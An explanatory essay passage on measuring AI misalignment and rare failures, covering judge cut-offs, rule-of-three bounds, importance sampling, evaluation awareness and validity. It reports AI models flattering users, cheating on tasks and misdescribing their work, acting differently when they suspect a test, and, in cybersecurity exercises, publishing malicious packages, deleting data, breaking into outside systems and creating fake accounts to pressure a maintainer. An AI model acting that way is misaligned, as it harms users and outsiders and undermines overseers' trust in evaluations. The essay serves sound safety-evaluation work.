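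The cut-offs also differ between studies. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used the same alignment cut-off as Betley and colleagues but discarded only answers with a coherence score below 30. A rambling, hostile answer with a coherence score of 40 would count as misaligned in that study, but Betley and colleagues would discard it.

Discarding incoherent answers also changes what the percentage means. Gupta and colleagues generated 1,200 answers from the model with unpopular tastes. Of these, 918 were coherent, and 54 of the coherent answers were misaligned. That is 5.88% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all the answers. If an assessor estimates risk by multiplying the rate by the total number of conversations, 4.5% is the better starting point. The assessor would also have to decide whether any of the 282 incoherent answers could hurt somebody.

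The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of judge. Besides the eight main questions, Betley and colleagues had written 48 others in advance to check that the effect was not limited to those eight. A referee noted that the misalignment rate on these 48 was about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact size of the effect was not very important, because they aimed to show that it exists. That is a fair defence of a discovery, but a risk estimate depends on the size of the effect.

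### Equal rates, different behaviour

Domingues and colleagues replaced the single rate with eight separate ones, for behaviours such as deception, discrimination, flattery and help with dangerous activities. They collected 3,202 test items from existing benchmarks and fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 combinations. For each fine-tuned model, they removed every item on the subject of its training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it would not count as emergent. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

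shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model discriminates in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards, the shift is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. A shift of 1 means that the model now discriminates in every answer.

The eight original questions measured overall damage fairly well. Their misalignment rates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours. The questions identified which behaviours had changed much less well. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Deception accounted for most of the largest differences.

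An assessor who relied on the eight original questions would also have judged two datasets harmless, even though they changed the models' behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none, but deception shifted by 0.31.

The shifts are easy to overestimate because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the deception items before fine-tuning. For a model that starts at 60%, a shift of 0.425 means a rise to 77%, which is still serious. Some of the change may also be lost ability. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, at 0.565, but its scores on ordinary tests of ability fell by 6.7 percentage points. A model that gets more facts wrong will score worse for hallucination even if it is no less honest.

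The best result in the study may be misleading too. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset, with an average shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method, which adjusts only some parts of a network, may have missed much of this model's unusual design. If so, a developer who fine-tuned the model differently could get a very different result. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so differences between models may partly reflect chance.

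### When a fix seems to work

Testers have the same measurement problems when they check whether a repair has worked. Several groups had reported that training a misaligned model on a few good examples quickly restores it. Rao and colleagues studied this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The misalignment rate dropped after only 40 safe examples and stayed low through the second round of risky advice, so at first the repair seemed to have worked very well and even made the model immune.

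Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They studied only one model, so other reported recoveries may still be real, but their result shows that a developer could easily approve a repair that depended on the length of the answers. Domingues and colleagues cite the further danger that some repairs only hide the problem. The repaired model passes the standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its earlier training data or contains some other trigger.

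### What a tester can do, and what it costs

The obvious way to look for unexpected behaviour is to ask more questions. Rao and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of eight questions, or 400 answers for each version of the model. Asking 3,202 questions ten times each would produce 32,020. To measure the change, the tester also needs the original model's answers to the same questions, which doubles the total to 64,040. If two judges each score every answer for behaviour and for coherence, they will produce 256,160 scores. A large developer can afford this for a major release, but probably not for every small fine-tuning run.

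Zhang and colleagues' work might reduce the amount of testing needed. They fitted a formula that uses the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. A tester could use such a formula to choose which questions to ask next. It can't replace testing, though, because the activations explained only 20–50% of the variation in harmfulness scores between questions, and fitting the formula requires scores from the fine-tuned model on some questions first.

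Adding more questions from existing benchmarks only tests for failures that somebody has already named. Domingues and colleagues give their judges a specific definition for each behaviour, because "is this deceptive?" is a clearer question than "is this misaligned?" and its scores are easier to interpret. But the vaguer question can catch failures that nobody expected. Nobody at a coding company would have written a test for praise of Hitler, but a judge asked only whether an answer fits human values would have caught it. A tester looking for unexpected behaviour therefore needs some open-ended questions and a general judge as well as the specific tests, and someone to read a sample of the answers.

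A matched control is a second model fine-tuned on the same prompts but with good replies. Domingues and colleagues had one for 12 of their 13 datasets, and the controls showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that the bad replies caused it. Chen and colleagues use a similar check, counting a behaviour as a failure only if it increases more than it does when the same model is trained on harmless data. A control requires a second set of replies, another training run and another full round of tests. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest adding a third model, trained on harmless but odd data. A buyer who has only the supplier's finished model usually can't make either control, and can at most compare that model with an earlier version.

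Using several judges is the easiest improvement, because they can all score the same answers. This shows how much the result depends on the judge, but agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share the same mistakes. People also need to score some of the answers, which takes more work. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between their scores and those of their main judge. Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the exact cut-offs and using misalignment rates only for comparison. A tester can then say that one version gave misaligned answers three times as often as another under the same judge, but has much less reason to say that the true rate is 6%.

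## Estimating how often a rare failure will happen

A tester can estimate the rate of a failure that occurs in 6% of answers by asking a few hundred questions. Many failures that matter for risk are thousands of times rarer, so a test of ordinary size will probably contain none of them. The tester then has to work out how high the failure rate could be, given that the test produced no failures.

### The rule of three

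Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least one of n tests would fail more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound when none fail. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

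For an AI system with 100 million uses a day, the rule gives these limits:

| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

The right-hand column gives an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But a developer who reports 10,000 tests without a failure has not ruled out 30,000 failures a day. One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 47 million tests to show a rate below 1 in 10 million.

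The cost depends on what a test involves. If one chatbot answer costs a cent to generate and score, 30 million tests cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford. If each test is a long programming task that costs $10, 30 million tests cost $300 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same limit in another way. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a clean run of length t, then

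chance that the next stretch of length s is also clean = t / (t + s)

A system that gets through a number of tests without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the same number again without failing. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the chance of no failures in the next 100 million uses is about 1 in 10,000.

### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

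Test sets often contain many versions of the same question. If a tester writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the set has 10,000 tests. If the wording made no difference, there would be only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.03%. But wording can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. So 10,000 reworded tests are equivalent to somewhere between 100 and 10,000 independent ones, and the tester doesn't know how many.

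Tests resemble real use most closely when they are built from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. This is much better than inventing questions, but people may use a more capable model for different things. Use also changes with the seasons, the news and the tools that a developer adds. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

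The system also changes, as developers revise a model's standing instructions and connect it to new tools without changing its name. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. They note that updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes slower changes in systems that use cameras and other sensors, such as dirt building up on a sensor. Strictly, a tester should start counting again from zero after every change to the system, including a repair, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

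The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, a clean run of 10,000 tests supports a bound of 0.06%, not 0.03%. If the judge can't recognise a particular kind of failure, the run gives no evidence of how often it happens.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem with the software that flies aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 1 in a billion. At that limit, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

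Fixing faults as testing reveals them doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with records from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th the ratio had risen to 70. Butler and Finelli extended a similar trend for another program and estimated that meeting their target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

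Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that a system handling one input a month meets the same target. Some uses of AI are closer to this exception than to flight control. For example, a firm that asks a model one question a day will ask about 3,650 in ten years. About 11,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the firm should expect no more than one failure in that time. The model's developer has a much harder problem if the model is used 100 million times a day.

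Cheap computing has since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then matter more. They also say that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system and on what else people know about it, and they reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit.

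### Why a bridge is easier

Engineers can open a bridge without first testing it with 30 million lorries because they know how steel behaves under load. They calculate the greatest load the bridge will meet and design it to carry several times as much. A beam that holds 30 tonnes will also hold 10, so one test covers a range of ordinary conditions. Designers of aircraft structures reason in much the same way, and they usually change a proven design a little at a time.

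Littlewood and Strigini explain why this reasoning rarely works for software. Programs usually fail on particular combinations of inputs, not because some measurable stress has become too great. The rewordings of the xenophobia request show that a language model has the same problem. The worst rewording means the same as the original but is far more dangerous, and there is no known quantity, equivalent to the load, that a tester could measure to predict the difference.

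Physical theory gives engineers a reason to expect a low failure rate before they test anything. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a tester wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can run the system for only a thousand, the tester must practically believe in the million hours from the start. The theory of structures can justify such a belief about a bridge. Justifying one about a language model would require knowing how its training data lead to its behaviour, and nobody knows this well enough, so the test results have to provide nearly all the evidence.

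Another way to make hardware reliable is to install several copies and let them vote. If three units each fail once in a million uses, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson tested whether this works for software by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are harder for everyone. Language models trained on much the same text probably share weaknesses too, so a developer who uses one model to check another can't estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates.

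Littlewood and Strigini quote aircraft certification guidance that sets no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could support one. The guidance relies on good practice instead. The two researchers prefer to design the system around the software so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's advice on doses provides the same kind of protection.

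### Searching and sampling

Testers can find rare failures much faster by deliberately searching for them. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, then improve on the prompts that come closest. This is a good way to find faults to repair, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

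Suppose a red team writes 1,000 hostile prompts and 50 of them succeed. The 5% success rate applies only to those prompts. If the system has 100 million uses a day, similar prompts would cause 50 failures a day if they made up 1 in 100,000 uses, and 5,000 if they made up 1 in 1,000. The red team's results would be the same in both cases, so the tester needs separate information about what users ask. Red-teaming can also find a failure so rare that no user will ever encounter it, or miss a common one because the testers were looking elsewhere.

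For deliberate misuse, though, the search may be more relevant. A determined attacker picks prompts that are likely to make the model fail, so a low failure rate in ordinary conversations is weak evidence about what the attacker can get it to do.

Sampling real use can measure how often a failure happens, unless the failure is too rare. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts from replayed conversations were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could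 happen almost 500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

*Importance sampling* combines a search with a correction that recovers the rate. Angell and colleagues changed a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered model and gave each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer in the original model / probability in the altered model

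The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an estimate of how often the original model answers harmfully. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in five. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will contain about 100 harmful ones, so the estimate is 100 × 1/2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had sampled 500 answers from the original model, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would have been about 5%.

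In experiments by Angell and colleagues, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on fairly small models. The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it never produces a kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate will probably be too low, and the tester can't detect this from the sample. The method estimates the failure rate for one prompt, so the tester still needs to know how often people send prompts like it.

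### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tried yet. Two prompts can both get a clean answer in a test even if one causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Testers normally count both as passes, which hides the difference in risk. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of causing a failure its *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every prompt in a sample and look at how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger.

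They draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many distributions, the theory gives this pattern for the worst prompt among n:

−log(elicitation probability) ≈ C / nᵏ

The constants C and k come from fitting a straight line, on suitable scales, to the ten highest values in the sample. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 fails once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts. Extending the pattern gives the last two rows:

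| Prompts | Failure rate of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures. But the forecast implies that, among 100,000 prompts, at least one will probably fail often enough for a persistent user to trigger a failure.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among tens of thousands. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all sample sizes was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than ten. The forecasts were too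 low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, was too low 72% of the time.

For these results, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because measuring an elicitation probability directly requires asking the same question many times. A model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed for such direct measurements. Angell and colleagues used it in their forecasts and found them accurate, but they split their reworded requests at random into a test set and a "deployment" set. Versions of the same request could therefore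 appear in both, which made the forecast easier than a real one.

The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than the samples, whereas using 1,000 prompts to predict failures across 100 million uses is a 100,000-fold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to hold at larger scales, but nobody can check this without running a test of that size.

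### Reaching the extreme in steps

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare behaviour in stages. Their method needs only the model's replies, so outsiders can use it. One behaviour they study is writing far too much, which wastes computing power. The tester starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest replies and makes small changes to them, accepting a change only if the new reply is at least as long as the shortest one kept. The tester then keeps the prompts with the longest replies from this new set and repeats the process. If the tester keeps the top 10% three times, and 20% of the replies in the final set exceed the length limit, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues made estimates for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as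 few as 200 replies.

The rate applies to the random starting prompts, which a program assembles from word fragments and which look little like what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer it for comparing models, not as a forecast of failures in use. The steps also need a behaviour that varies by degree. A reply can be slightly too long, but if a model either leaks a password or doesn't, the tester has no near misses to follow.

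Hidden triggers cause the same difficulty for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Betley's team trained a model to misbehave only when a message contained a particular word, and prompts without that word might show no rising trend to extend. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, using the prompts people send. This would keep the sample up to date as use changes, but it could reveal a trigger only after somebody had used it.

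## Judging whether test results hold in real use

A large sample makes a test result precise, but the result can still mislead an assessor about how a system will behave in use. The test may not measure what it is supposed to measure, which designers of psychological tests call poor *construct validity*. For example, a test of "honesty" that only checks whether a model gets facts right has this problem, because a model can be wrong without deceiving anyone. Even a test that measures the right thing may have poor *external validity*, meaning that the system behaves differently in the test setting than in everyday use.

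A test can get its setting right and its measurements wrong, or the reverse. In 2025 OpenAI tested an update on real ChatGPT users, which is about as close to everyday use as a test can get, but its measurements missed the fault that mattered. In 2026 Anthropic recorded how its models attack computer networks, which was what it wanted to know, but some of the networks it thought were simulations were not.

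### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI updated the model every few months. The company tested many small post-training changes separately, combined them into one model and tested that model before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update was meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward during reinforcement learning for the kind of reply that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

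The company then ran offline evaluations on the combined model, using fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers who talked to the model at length reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None had instructions to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

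OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over its testers' vague unease and released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour, called *sycophancy*, can be dangerous for someone who is unwell or about to make a bad decision. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

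OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of their work was yet part of those checks. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but a model can also flatter a well-meaning user into a bad decision. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

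The trial with users could hardly have filled the gap, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, the same bias affects both the training and the test, and a more sycophantic model scores better on the test. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, but OpenAI took it as evidence that the replies were good for them. A user who is told that a reckless business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and regret the plan months later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

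OpenAI's second account adds that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. It suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose training scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and three changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.4:

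| Changes applied | Honest reply's lead | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Honest |
| Any one | 0.6 | Honest |
| Any two | 0.2 | Honest |
| All three | −0.2 | Flattering |

A tester who recorded only which reply the model preferred would see no difference after any single change, but measuring the size of the lead would show it shrinking from 1.0 to 0.6 and give some warning. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. But a developer only has to test the combination it intends to release. OpenAI tested the combination it planned to release, but did not test it for sycophancy.

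The company calls this explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

OpenAI says it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. That may be right, but OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they always find something slightly off, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

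### When the model suspects a test

A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. This *evaluation awareness* has become more common as models have improved. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The company's newest models do so more often than those it released earlier in 2026.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, a high score for evaluation awareness in 43% of the conversations in its automated audit. Three slightly older models got high scores in 36%, 35% and 32% of conversations. A high score means that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made. A conversation in which the model suspected a test but acted no differently would get a lower score, so 43%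 is not the share of conversations in which it suspected a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how often a model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports a rate of 96% for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The model may have considered this possibility without believing it, and the rate may differ in ordinary use.

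Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's own remark that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. A short calculation shows how much harder. If s is the share of test conversations in which the model suspects a test, then

failure rate in the test = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

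Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test conversations and misbehaves in 1% of all test conversations. If all the failures come from the 4% in which it suspected nothing, its failure rate in those is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. If they all come from the other 96%, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is zero. For a model that rarely suspects a test in everyday use, the test result is therefore compatible with any everyday failure rate from 0% to 25%, and repeating the test would not narrow that range.

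Testers could separately count the conversations in which the model does not suspect a test, but there would be only 40 in 1,000, and even 40 without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of 7.5%. These conversations may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because the model is less suspicious of easy tasks. Identifying them is also difficult because a model may not always say when it suspects a test, as Anthropic noted in its June 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

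Assessors most need to know how a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. A quick experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) provides some outside evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. On a task that tempts models to cheat, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a test of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same addition made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

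peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But another of peralice's results raises a doubt about construct validity. On a set of tasks designed as traps for cheats, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. At first this looked like a large gain in honesty. Then peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, and that it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap. In peralice's view, it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The low score may therefore measure how well the model recognises traps, even though the test is supposed to measure cheating.

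### Tests whose own premises were false

In the summer of 2026, models were found to have done serious harm to real systems while describing them as simulated. People usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine on a network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, built by an outside firm called Irregular, in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in July.

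Anthropic followed this in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
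- An internal research model broke into a system belonging to an unrelated organisation, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried repeatedly to give up. A fault in the test prevented it from stopping, and it went on to break into an outsider's system.

The immediate failure was in the test setup, and it undermined the measurements as well as the security. Anthropic thought it was measuring what its models would do in a sealed simulation. The simulation was not sealed in these runs, so every conclusion that assumed it was sealed was wrong. Even careful statistical analysis of the scores would not have revealed the error. An assessor can find this kind of false assumption only by checking the setup itself, for example by testing every possible route to the internet before the exercise begins.

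Anthropic first said the models had behaved much as anyone might if given false information, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind, mainly because of Mythos 5. When researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of that model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence, but had interpreted it in the way that let it carry on with its task.

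The researchers also replayed the run from shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, and made it clearer that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model always abandoned its original route only when the system's output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. Anthropic concedes that it should not have used what the model wrote to make strong claims about what the model believed.

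A model's belief that a situation was fake is a reason to dismiss a bad test result only if the model can tell a simulation from the real world and acts on the difference. Mythos 5 met neither condition. Anthropic suspects that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

### How the rate depends on the setting

Tests before release had given little warning. In June, Anthropic had judged the behaviour of Mythos 5 roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it built a simulated exercise that a model could complete only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The earlier tests missed this difference because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise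 that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers that a mistake. As with GPT-4o, people who tried the model clearly preferred it, and that outweighed a weak warning about its behaviour.

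AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, in tests where it had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

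These sources provide three very different rates for roughly the same kind of behaviour:

| Setting | Runs with harmful or unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's past exercises in which a model could have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI's exercise with the internet on, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 82% |

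Most of the difference probably comes from the setting, although the first row covers several models and each organisation counted slightly different actions. In many of the 141,006 runs, the model may have had no reason to look beyond its target. In the last row, it could not succeed without doing so, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. None of these figures is the rate in everyday use, and Anthropic says it does not know how often users give a model an impossible task and unclear limits.

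Newer models did better in the same simulated exercise, with rates of 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence that training contributes. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 given more training exercises on accepting failure averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic measured this in simulations too. The newer models acted harmfully only when they stated that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these exercises.

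Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran their own replications for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. After these incidents that is the sensible default, though it will sometimes count against a model that correctly recognised a fictional exercise. Good behaviour calls for more caution, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave well for that reason.

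### Getting closer to real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. For example, OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations, which would have given a sycophantic model many chances to flatter, though somebody would have had to score the replies for flattery to detect it. Anthropic is adding tests that run for thousands of steps, involve several models at once or cannot be completed as written. But realism can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had provided internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted access and began to monitor runs as they happened. The tests are now safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would not face the same restrictions. Simulated people are also an imperfect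 substitute for real ones, because a language model writes their messages and the model under test may notice.

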